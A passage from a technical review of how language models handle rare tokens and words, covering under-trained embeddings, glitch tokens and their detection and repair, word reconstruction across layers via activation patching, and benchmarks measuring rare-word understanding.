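Leaving the rare vectors untrained more than doubled the spread of the whole embedding table, although it naturally ruined the prediction of rare tokens. Removing only the pushes between rare tokens did little. The harmful pushes came from contexts where a more common token comes next, and removing them cut rare-token perplexity to about a tenth of its original value.

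Yu and colleagues propose adaptive gradient gating, which weakens these pushes more for rarer tokens. If a rare token appeared $a$ times over the last $K$ training steps, the method multiplies the push by $a/K$. In a further comparison, this cut rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity unchanged at 15.51. It also raised the number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human text.

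The paper's title slightly overstates these results. When rare tokens train normally, the vectors of frequent tokens become less evenly spread, but the model predicts frequent tokens almost as well (16.58 against 16.48). Most of the practical damage is to the rare tokens, at least in a small model trained on one corpus.

### When one table does both jobs

Some models keep separate input and output tables, while others tie them, using one table for both. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists GPT-2 and the first Gemma models as tied, and Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 as untied.

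When a model has separate input and output embedding tables, training updates to the output table don't change the input embeddings. If a token is absent from the training text, its input row either stays at its small random starting value or shrinks towards zero because of weight decay, which pulls learned numbers slightly towards zero at each step. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applied no weight decay to its embeddings, and GPT-NeoX applied it only to rows in use, so unused rows in those models did not shrink to zero.

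When the input and output embeddings share a table, each output-side update also changes the vector the model uses to read the token. Training therefore does change a rare token's vector, but the vector mostly reflects the contexts where the token does not occur, which are nearly the same for all rare tokens. For this reason, Land and Bartolo expect the vectors of untrained tokens to point in a similar direction. This would explain why the deliberately unused entries of Gemma 3, described earlier, resemble one another closely. Tying gives rare tokens more training signal, but little of it helps distinguish them from one another.

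### Supplying the token's identity at every layer

TIDE, the design that Jaiswal and colleagues propose, tries to help rare tokens by changing the model itself. To the usual embedding table it adds $K$ further tables, each with a row of its own for every vocabulary entry, and it lets every layer draw on them. If $M_k(v)$ is the row for token $v$ in table $k$, rescaled to a standard length, layer $\ell$ computes

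$$h^{\ell} = (\text{ordinary output of the layer}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^{\ell} \, M_k(v).$$

A small router sets the weights $\alpha_k^{\ell}$ based on the contextual representation at that point. The router can also give weight to an empty slot that contributes nothing, which lets a layer ignore the extra tables. In the last layer of a trained model, the empty slot received 53% of the weight for the rarest tenth of tokens and 89% for the most common tenth, so the model used the tables much more for rare tokens.

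Part of the reasoning behind TIDE concerns tokens that occur in near-identical contexts, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or 1847 and 1851. Jaiswal and colleagues put such pairs into otherwise identical template sentences and found that their contextual representations stayed very close through most layers of an ordinary model. The feed-forward part of a layer has limited ability to separate them, because it works on each position's vector separately and can stretch a difference only so far. If two inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart, the feed-forward part can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, and the task needs outputs a distance $C$ apart, then at least one output must be wrong by $(C - L\delta)/2$ or more.

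The bound is correct, but it applies to one layer at a time. Jaiswal and colleagues go further and argue that once the middle layers erase a distinction, it is permanently lost. Their measurements suggest this did not happen to most of the pairs, because the distances grew again in the last few layers, so some difference, however small, must have survived.

TIDE improves the prediction of rare tokens. The test compared two models with about one billion parameters in their main network, both trained on 200 billion tokens. With eight extra tables, the average error on the rarest tenth of tokens fell by 0.704, so the model gave the right token about twice the probability. On the most common tenth, it fell by 0.068, which corresponds to a probability about 7% higher. Two tables gave roughly 55% of the improvement on rare tokens that 24 tables gave. Average accuracy on eight general benchmarks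 rose from 61.4% to 63.7% with 24 tables, and a model with three billion parameters improved from 67.2% to 68.3% with eight tables.

Jaiswal and colleagues say that $K$ tables give each token $K$ times the gradient signal. But all the tables learn from the same occurrences, so a token that appears ten times still provides only ten contexts. TIDE models also have many more parameters than the ordinary models in the comparison, although the extra tables can be stored on disk and add little computation. The gain on rare tokens could come from this added capacity, the direct route into the upper layers, or the extra gradient, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

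### How vocabularies acquire glitch tokens

The most extreme cases are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. Some of these, known as glitch tokens, make a model misread its input or fail to reproduce it. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single entry in the GPT-2 tokenizer. When users asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to repeat it, the model returned "Distribute".

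Such entries can arise because developers usually build the tokenizer first, often on a smaller and different collection of text. A string that is frequent in that collection gets an entry, but if the model's training text lacks the string, the entry's vector gets no training. Land and Bartolo traced several strange entries in StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, to single files. One was a program that repeated a long run of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another was a file of solutions to a word game, which listed Swiss German words by dialect.

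Land and Bartolo's survey of open models includes something close to a natural experiment, because several developers reused an existing tokenizer with new training text. For each model, Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of the vocabulary that looked most likely to be under-trained and counted the entries they could confirm.

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
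| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the same text as their tokenizer and have very few under-trained tokens. OLMo used that tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has more than ten times as many. "SolidGoldMagikarp" fits this pattern: the test confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2 itself. Across all the models, severely under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

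### Detection from the vectors

Land and Bartolo's method for finding suspicious entries follows from the way the tables train. If the input table is separate, they look for the shortest input vectors. If the model ties its tables, they start from a set $R$ of entries that are almost certainly untrained, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later use, and average their output vectors:

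$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} w_i.$$

They then rank all other entries by how closely their vectors point in the direction of $u$. To confirm a candidate, they give the model repetitive prompts that would make it almost certain to produce the candidate if it were an ordinary token. If the candidate's probability stays below 1% in every prompt, they classify it as under-trained.

OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Land and Bartolo could check the ranking against real counts. The ranking tracked token counts across the whole frequency range, not just among the rarest tokens. When the researchers ran the prompts on the entire vocabulary, they found 191 bad entries, more than 90% of which were in the suspicious 2%.

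Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, also uses only the output table, breaking it down into its main directions and listing the tokens that score highest along each. In GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, this method picked out a Chinese entry that users already knew to be a glitch token. In Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring tokens along one of the strongest directions were English words spelled with the long "s" of old printed books, and their vectors were extremely similar. Miyashita concludes that the training text contained a great many old books. That may be true, but under-training could also explain the similarity. Land and Bartolo had found entries with the long "s" among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, and under-trained tokens have similar vectors whatever they mean.

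### Repeating, spelling and counting letters

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched much more broadly. They asked a model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it out and count its characters. If the model failed any of the three tests, they counted the entry as a glitch token. By this standard, 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8 27B are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 bad entries in the earlier Llama 3 8B, or 0.43% of its vocabulary.

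A model's failure to spell a token or count its letters is weak evidence that the token has a bad embedding. The model receives the token as a single vector with no letters in it, so it can spell the token only if training taught it which letters belong to that vector. The vector can represent the token's meaning very well even if the model can't spell it. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, which suggests that the failures are related to particular tokens. But tokens also differ in length and in how often people spell them out, and neither has much to do with how well the model has learned their meaning.

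Their counts for models of different sizes help here. The table sorts the failures so that each token appears only once.

| Model | Fails to repeat | Repeats but fails to spell | Fails only at counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 |

Models in the same family share a vocabulary and are usually trained on much the same text, so a rare token is about equally rare for the larger and smaller models. In each family, the larger model has less than half as many counting-only failures, so those failures seem to depend largely on the model's general skill. The larger model has only 14% fewer failures to repeat in Llama and 7% fewer in Gemma, which is consistent with those failures coming mostly from the tokens themselves.

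Even the repetition test probably overstates the problem. It requires an exact match, and Land and Bartolo note that models often return an equivalent token without its leading space. Tang and colleagues also tested a sample of their glitch tokens on three practical tasks: answering questions about a named thing, copying text and completing names in code. Across five models, about 29% of the sampled tokens caused no failure in any of the three tasks.

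### Repair by splitting the token again

If a vocabulary entry has a poor vector, the model may do better when the same string is split into well-trained pieces. Deleting the merge rule that creates the entry forces this split. When Tang and colleagues tried this, they repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B, but they broke so many good tokens that the total number of failures rose in both models. The good tokens broke because merges build on one another. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stops the tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure", which had worked well.

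GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and changes its output. For each glitch token, the program looks for other ways to cover the same bytes with entries that passed all three tests. It ranks these splits by how reliable their pieces are, alone and next to each other, and tries up to eight of them on the model. A split has to pass one check for each skill, and the program then scores it on 12 further prompts:

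$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}.$$

Here $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of prompts the split repairs, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number it breaks, $m_+$ the number the original token passed, and $\Delta$ the number of tokens the split adds. The best split goes into a replacement table if it scores above 0.05 and passes four more prompts. When the model is in use, the program swaps in the replacement wherever the glitch token occurs. Ordinary tokens keep their normal encoding, so on their own they cannot get worse.

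GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. The best earlier method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 70.73%. GlitchPatch also repaired 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition test, which suggests that smaller pieces do more than make spelling and counting easier. Splitting every glitch token into the smallest pieces, characters or bytes, repaired only about half of them in the three models that Tang and colleagues tried.

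The gain was smaller on practical tasks, where accuracy on questions, copying and code names rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. In Qwen3.8 27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no usable replacement because they are already single bytes or similarly short. The table of replacements is specific to one version of one model, and rebuilding it takes between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight data-centre GPUs. The method also doesn't help with rare words that are already split into common tokens, because it only replaces bad vocabulary entries.

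### Reports of glitch tokens in recent models

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite an online post for each. Only the post on GPT-5 clearly describes glitch tokens.

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Lennart Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word for "people", which is close in meaning but in the wrong language and script. Finke had found the Abkhaz word by examining the embeddings of gpt-oss, whose weights are public, and tried it on GPT-5 on the basis that both models use the same tokenizer. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss*, describes this tokenizer as an extension of the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke also tested Chinese tokens from gambling and adult websites. For more than a third of these, GPT-5 failed to give a correct translation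 in four attempts, while Claude 4, the control, translated every one.

Finke's entries had unusually long vectors, so a search for short ones would have missed them. A reader cautioned in a comment on the post that many factors affect an embedding's length, so it is not conclusive without further experiments.

The source for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum with a title that describes an infinite repetition loop. The title does not mention a faulty vocabulary entry, and models can fall into loops for many reasons.

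The source for Claude Opus 5 describes a different problem, one involving very common English words rather than rare tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong user Hruss, reports that when a user sends only "see the below" followed by a dash, Claude often continues the message as if it were writing the user's missing text. Variants such as "see the math proof below" have a similar effect. Hruss attributes this to the model treating the message as an incomplete prompt and filling in the rest.

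## How a model rebuilds a word from its pieces

Language models often process a word correctly even when its pieces give no useful clue to its meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". No row of the embedding table holds the meaning of the whole word, so later layers have to assemble it, a process researchers call detokenization.

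### What a layer does with the pieces

Each layer has two parts, and both add something to the vector at every position. If $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, then attention first gathers information from the positions up to $t$, and a feed-forward network processes the result:

$$a_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1, \dots, h_t), \qquad h'_t = a_t + \mathrm{FF}(a_t).$$

The feed-forward network works on $a_t$ alone, so it can use an earlier piece only if attention has already brought in something from it. In a generative model, attention can't look ahead either. After "n", "ort" and "he", the word could still turn out to be "northern", so the model can only put "northeastern" together at the last piece, "astern". (Encoders such as BERT attend in both directions. The experiments below all concern generative models.)

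Feucht and colleagues found signs that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B rebuild words from their pieces. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from the vector at one position, the token there and the tokens before it. At the last piece of a split word, the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers, which did not happen at other tokens. This is probably because the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word.

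### Reading the word from its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked directly for the rebuilt word in the model's internal vectors. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and artificially split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the vector at "ts" was closer to the embedding of "cats" than to any other token's embedding. In Llama 2 7B, this was true in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. For words split by typos, the figure was 66%.

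Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no single embedding to compare with the vector, so Kaplan and colleagues used the model itself to read it. They inserted the vector from the word's last piece into a prompt to repeat a word twice. If the model then writes out all the pieces, that one vector must identify the whole word. Most words became readable after three to five layers, though some took up to 15, and about 23% were not readable at any layer.

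Llama 2 may understand some of the 23% of split words it failed on. The test requires the model to produce several tokens from a single vector, and it might fail to do so even for a word it understands well. A model could also repeat a drug's name without having any information about the drug. Llama 3 8B and Yi-6B did better on this test than Llama 2.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the same test to parts of words, mainly in the newer Qwen3-30B. They found that models tend to assemble words progressively from left to right. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The vector at "ay" already reads as "Lay" in the first layer, and the full name appears at "la" in the fifth. New embeddings they built from these vectors worked poorly in languages the model does not officially support, probably because the vectors are weaker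 there.

### Whether the model needs the rebuilt word

To test whether a model uses the word it rebuilds, Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into pieces and asked Llama 2 for their capitals. It answered 95% correctly with intact names and 88% with split ones. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random lowered it to 74%. The model therefore relies on the rebuilt name to answer.

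*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence in text split into single letters. This helps explain why models tolerate unusual splits. At the positions of a word's letters, the researchers removed the part of each vector that points towards the whole word. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal began in the early layers, but hardly at all when it began in the late ones. Blocking attention between a word's letters in the early layers also reduced accuracy.

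The share of words a model recovers poorly predicts how much accuracy it loses. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5 7B recovered at most 54% of the original tokens and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Timing may partly explain this, since the Llama model recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers.

### How attention finds the right piece

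Attention consists of several parallel units called heads, each of which scores the earlier tokens to decide how much to take from them. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied these scores in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. One part of the score depends only on the embeddings of the current token, $e_i$, and the earlier token, $e_j$:

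$$\frac{e_i W e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $W$ is a matrix the head has learned and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ rescale the vectors. Since this needs no input text, Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for the whole vocabulary.

Out of 50,257 tokens, one attention head scores "sap" and "Al" highest for "iens", which they complete as "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", it scores "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest. The head's average AUROC was 0.88, which means roughly that a token's frequent partners outrank other tokens 88% of the time. Other parts of the score favour nearby tokens, whatever they are.

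So this head has learned which tokens often occur together, whether or not they form a word. If the pieces of a technical term rarely appear together in training, the head has little chance to learn that they belong together. This weakness is plausible, but Kamoda and colleagues did not test for it. They also do not explain how the model switches the mechanism off when the current token is already a complete word.

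### Activation patching

Activation patching can show what information part of a model's computation carries, while deleting that part shows only whether the model depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input.

*PatchLens* (2026) uses two landmarks to illustrate how to find where a model holds information. The experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal vectors. The model answers "Paris". In a second run, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector carries information about which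 landmark the prompt names. If the answer stays the same, the information must be elsewhere. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model holds the information.

### Comparing a split word with the whole word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to find out which parts of a model rebuild a word. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and 8,933 English words that its tokenizer keeps whole. They ran each word through the model intact and also split in two, then compared the contextual representations near the end of the network. They call the similarity canonicity:

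$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{last piece}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{whole word}}\right).$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter measure it at layer 30 of 32 because the final layer reshapes the vectors to predict the next token.

Canonicity is closely related to whether the model makes the same prediction after a split word as after the intact one. The most likely next token was the same 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

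When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", for example, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". The table gives two more examples.

| Input | Canonicity | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| shown | (intact) | in, on, below |
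| sh-own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show-n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | (intact) | household, income, sal |
| med-ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media-n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

A linguist would prefer "advance-d" to "ad-vanced" and "show-n" to "sh-own", but the model does much worse with the linguist's splits. Busigin and Pinter chose the words in the table from those with the largest difference between the best and worst split, so they are extreme cases. Still, they show that a model can do badly with a split that follows the structure of the word.

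### Separating attention from the feed-forward network

Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words to separate the two parts of a layer. The words in each pair share one piece, but one split works well and the other badly.

"Po-or" and "err-or" share their last piece. The first has a canonicity of 0.91 and the second 0.48. The embedding of "or" is identical in both, so any difference at that position has to come from the earlier piece, through attention. Busigin and Pinter ran "err-or" but replaced the attention output at "or" with the one from "po-or". They then measured how far the final vector had moved towards the model's vector for "poor":

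$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}},$$

where each $c$ is the similarity to the intact word from the successful split. Across 6,409 such pairs, patching the attention output of Layer 1 raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, against 0.91 for the successful split. This closes 53% of the gap. (Layer 1 is the second layer, because the count starts at zero.) No other single component had as large an effect.

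In the other pairs, both words start with the same piece, like "fo-lder", which works, and "fo-od", which doesn't. Here attention brings nearly the same information to the last piece in both runs. Patching the Layer 1 attention output closes only 1% of the gap, while patching the Layer 1 feed-forward output closes 53%. So attention passes on a signal from the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the embedding of the last piece.

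Layer 1 attention also passes information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the first experiment with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split ones. The attention patch also changed the model's predictions. Its most likely next token matched the one after the successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. The successful splits themselves matched in 60.4% of cases. A patch from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

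Attention contributes only a weak signal. Three heads produce most of it, and their output points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine of 0.053. The feed-forward network completes the reconstruction, but it is less clear how. Kaplan and colleagues describe this step as retrieval from an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. But when Busigin and Pinter gradually turned the Layer 1 feed-forward output up from zero, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude that the network does not simply look up a stored entry.

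Whether the model looks a word up or composes it gradually matters for rare words, because a lookup would either find the word or not, whereas gradual composition could leave it half built. The smooth curve doesn't quite settle which of these happens. It appears to be an average over many words, and the average could be smooth even if the curve for each word jumped at a different point.

### Longer words and other models

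Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild, but not proportionally more. In Llama 2, the vector at the last piece has closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help by relaying information from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at once, canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

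They found the same division of labour in all twelve models they examined, but the number of layers involved varied widely. The table shows, for six of these models, the first layer at which the vector at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
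| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The difference corresponds to how each model represents token order. Rotary encoding and ALiBi give attention the distance between two tokens. GPT-Neo and GPT-2 learn a vector for each position, so attention has to compute which token comes immediately before. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this takes extra layers, but they have not tested it. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are useful to compare because they share a tokenizer and training text, although GPT-J is more than four times as large.

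### Predicting failure from the early layers

If a model rebuilds words this early, a failure should be detectable before the model writes anything. Busigin and Pinter separately averaged the Layer 2 vectors for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new vector's position along it is its score. On words not used to compute the direction, a successful split scored higher than a failed one 94% of the time when the word stood alone (an AUROC of 0.94) and 97% of the time in sentences from Wikipedia. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words alone and from about 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

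These numbers overstate how well the probe would work as a warning system. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. A warning system would also have to work on words with no single-token version, and no one has tried the probe on those.

### Rare words with no token of their own

Canonicity requires an intact word for comparison, so every word in the study has its own token. Most rare and technical terms don't, and Busigin and Pinter say it is an open question whether their mechanism applies to them. The closest evidence comes from a patching experiment on drug names in *What's in a Name?* (2026), where the effect of a name's ending first appears at the last piece, in roughly layers 2 to 10. This suggests that the model also combines the pieces of technical terms there, but it doesn't show that the resulting representation is good.

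Canonicity also assumes that the model's vector for the intact word is correct. For a glitch token, that vector is the problem, so a split that produces a different one may be an improvement. Even for ordinary words, a vector can differ from the intact one and still be useful. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, added the vectors of two pieces and tested whether a rotation learned from other words would make the whole word's vector the closest one to the sum. This worked well in Gemma 2, but in Llama 3 it worked poorly unless the model had processed both pieces together. Yet in all six models they studied, a simple classifier could distinguish roots, like "dog", from words built from parts, like "hotpot", nearly as well from the sums as from the whole-word vectors. This distinction is only a small part of a word's meaning, but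 the sums preserved it even when they didn't closely match the whole-word vectors.

In another experiment, more relevant to rare words, Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 words that Llama 2 receives in two to four pieces and made nonwords by shuffling those pieces, keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. They then used a classifier to distinguish words from nonwords based only on the vector at the last piece. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%, so the distinction mostly emerges once the word is complete.

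Because these words have no token of their own, the result extends the evidence to words that Busigin and Pinter had to leave out. Kaplan and colleagues report that the real words the classifier took for gibberish were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". This is consistent with models rebuilding rare words less reliably, but the report only describes the errors and does not measure how they vary with word frequency. Llama 2's training text probably contained a fair amount about Unitarianism, and a wrong classification does not show that the model misunderstands the word, because the classifier tests only whether the vector resembles those of other words.

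## How understanding of a word varies with its frequency in training text

Evidence that language models handle rare words worse than common ones predates the work on rebuilt words. The experiment that first drew attention to the problem had BERT complete sentences and did not examine its internal vectors.

### Asking BERT what a kumquat is

In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2020) gave BERT short sentences with a gap at the end. For "A lime is a", the most probable words were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit". For "A kumquat is a", they were "noun", "horse" and "dog".

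The WNLaMPro (WordNet Language Model Probing) test has about 21,800 entries. Most give a word, a relation and a list of acceptable answers from WordNet, while a smaller set pairs misspelled words with their corrections. Each relation has a few fill-in patterns, such as "X is the opposite of" or "X is a kind of". Every acceptable answer is a single token in BERT's vocabulary, so only the word in the question can be rare. The test scores each entry by BERT's best result across all its patterns and answers, because the aim is to test understanding of the word, not the pattern.

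If the best acceptable answer is in place $r$ on BERT's list, the entry scores $1/r$, or zero if no acceptable answer is in the first 100. The average over all entries $D$ is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(x)}.$$

Schick and Schütze sorted the words into three bands: rare (fewer than 10 occurrences), medium (10 to 99) and frequent (100 or more).

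| Relation | Example | Base: rare | Base: medium | Base: frequent | Large: rare | Large: medium | Large: frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | new: old | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 | 0.234 | 0.218 | 0.541 |
| Kind of thing | lingonberry: fruit | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.462 |
| Related noun | samosa: pizza | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 | 0.174 | 0.210 | 0.337 |
| Misspelling | chepmistry: chemistry | 0.020 | – | – | 0.062 | – | – |

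BERT would score 0.147 if the first acceptable noun always came about seventh, and 0.294 if it came third or fourth. Opposites go against the trend, with rare words scoring higher than medium-frequency ones, but those two bands have only 41 and 59 entries.

For related nouns, most of the improvement came at around 256 occurrences. Up to that point, the most common result was that the first acceptable answer ranked below 64th. Above it, more than half of the words had an acceptable answer in the top 16.

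These counts come from a Wikipedia corpus of just under a billion words, while BERT's training text had about 3.3 billion, including thousands of books. A word that occurs 256 times in the Wikipedia corpus would occur about 850 times in BERT's training text if it were equally common in both, and some "rare" words may be fairly common in novels. The bands are therefore more reliable for ranking words by frequency than for estimating how often each one appeared in BERT's training text.

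### Replacing familiar words with rare synonyms

A companion paper by the same two researchers, *BERTRAM* (2019), measures how rare words affect performance on ordinary classification tasks, rather than on completing phrases such as "A kumquat is a". Standard test sets contain too few rare words for this, so Schick and Schütze added some using a procedure they call rarification.

Researchers trained BERT on a task and kept only the test examples it classified correctly. For each example, a program hid one word at a time to find the one BERT's answer depended on most. If hiding that word did not change the answer, the program hid another, up to five in all. It then replaced the hidden words with synonyms or misspellings that occur fewer than 100 times in a corpus of Wikipedia and books. "Laundry" became "washables", and a "japanese actor" became a "nipponese histrion".

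BERT gets every example right with the original words and every example wrong with those words hidden, so its accuracy with the rare replacements shows how often they convey enough of the meaning. Replacing one or two words in each text reduced accuracy from 100% to 50.5% on an entailment task, 56.5% on sorting news stories by subject and 49.3% on sorting encyclopedia entries by type. Accuracy was higher when the replacements were more frequent. Misspellings reduced accuracy more than synonyms did, particularly for the encyclopedia entries (46.0% with misspellings, 57.6% with synonyms), so the overall figures overstate the effect of rare words themselves. Quite a few human readers would also have trouble with a replacement like "histrion".

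White and Arase (2026) used a similar idea to test newer models in *FreqBLiMP*. For 67 patterns of English grammar, they generated pairs of sentences, one correct and one faulty, with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. Words in the rarest band occur roughly 16 to 160 times per billion words. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

Across seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families, average accuracy fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with the rarest. The drop was much larger when the answer depended on a particular word. For example, "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is correct, but replacing "lugged" with "lolled" makes it incorrect because "loll" can't take an object. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether such sentences were acceptable, accuracy fell from 91%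 to 76%. On subject-verb agreement, which can be judged from word endings, it rose from 92% to 94%.

People have trouble with rare words too. On a sample of the patterns where the models declined, three native speakers could not decide on 16% of the pairs with common words and 33% of those with the rarest. For over half of the undecided pairs with the rarest words, they said they did not know some of the words. The models' accuracy on the same sample fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points on pairs where at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence.

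### Counts from the models' own training text

WNLaMPro, rarification and FreqBLiMP all estimate word frequency from outside sources. An exact count requires the training text, which is easiest to get for small models. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) used 16 models from BabyLM, a competition for models trained on no more than 100 million words. All 16 were trained on the competition's official English corpora, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million.

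One test of meaning swaps two equally rare words between sentences. To illustrate with common words, swapping "cat" and "boat" turns "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" into "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea." The model should assign the original sentences a higher probability, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was 32 points lower for words that occurred once in the training text than for words that occurred at least 512 times in models trained on the smaller corpus, and 29 points lower in models trained on the larger one. On grammatical agreement, the drops were 13 and 8 points. Even for words that occurred once, the models did better than chance, possibly because the pieces of the word provided clues.

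Most of the evidence for large models concerns facts about named things. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts only approximate the number of relevant documents. In a check of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

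Few subjects appear in anywhere near 10,000 documents. *LMEnt* (2025) presents a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with every mention of a person, place or thing labelled. About three quarters of the roughly 4.3 million entities hyperlinked in the text have ten or fewer links, and only 13,000 have more than a thousand.

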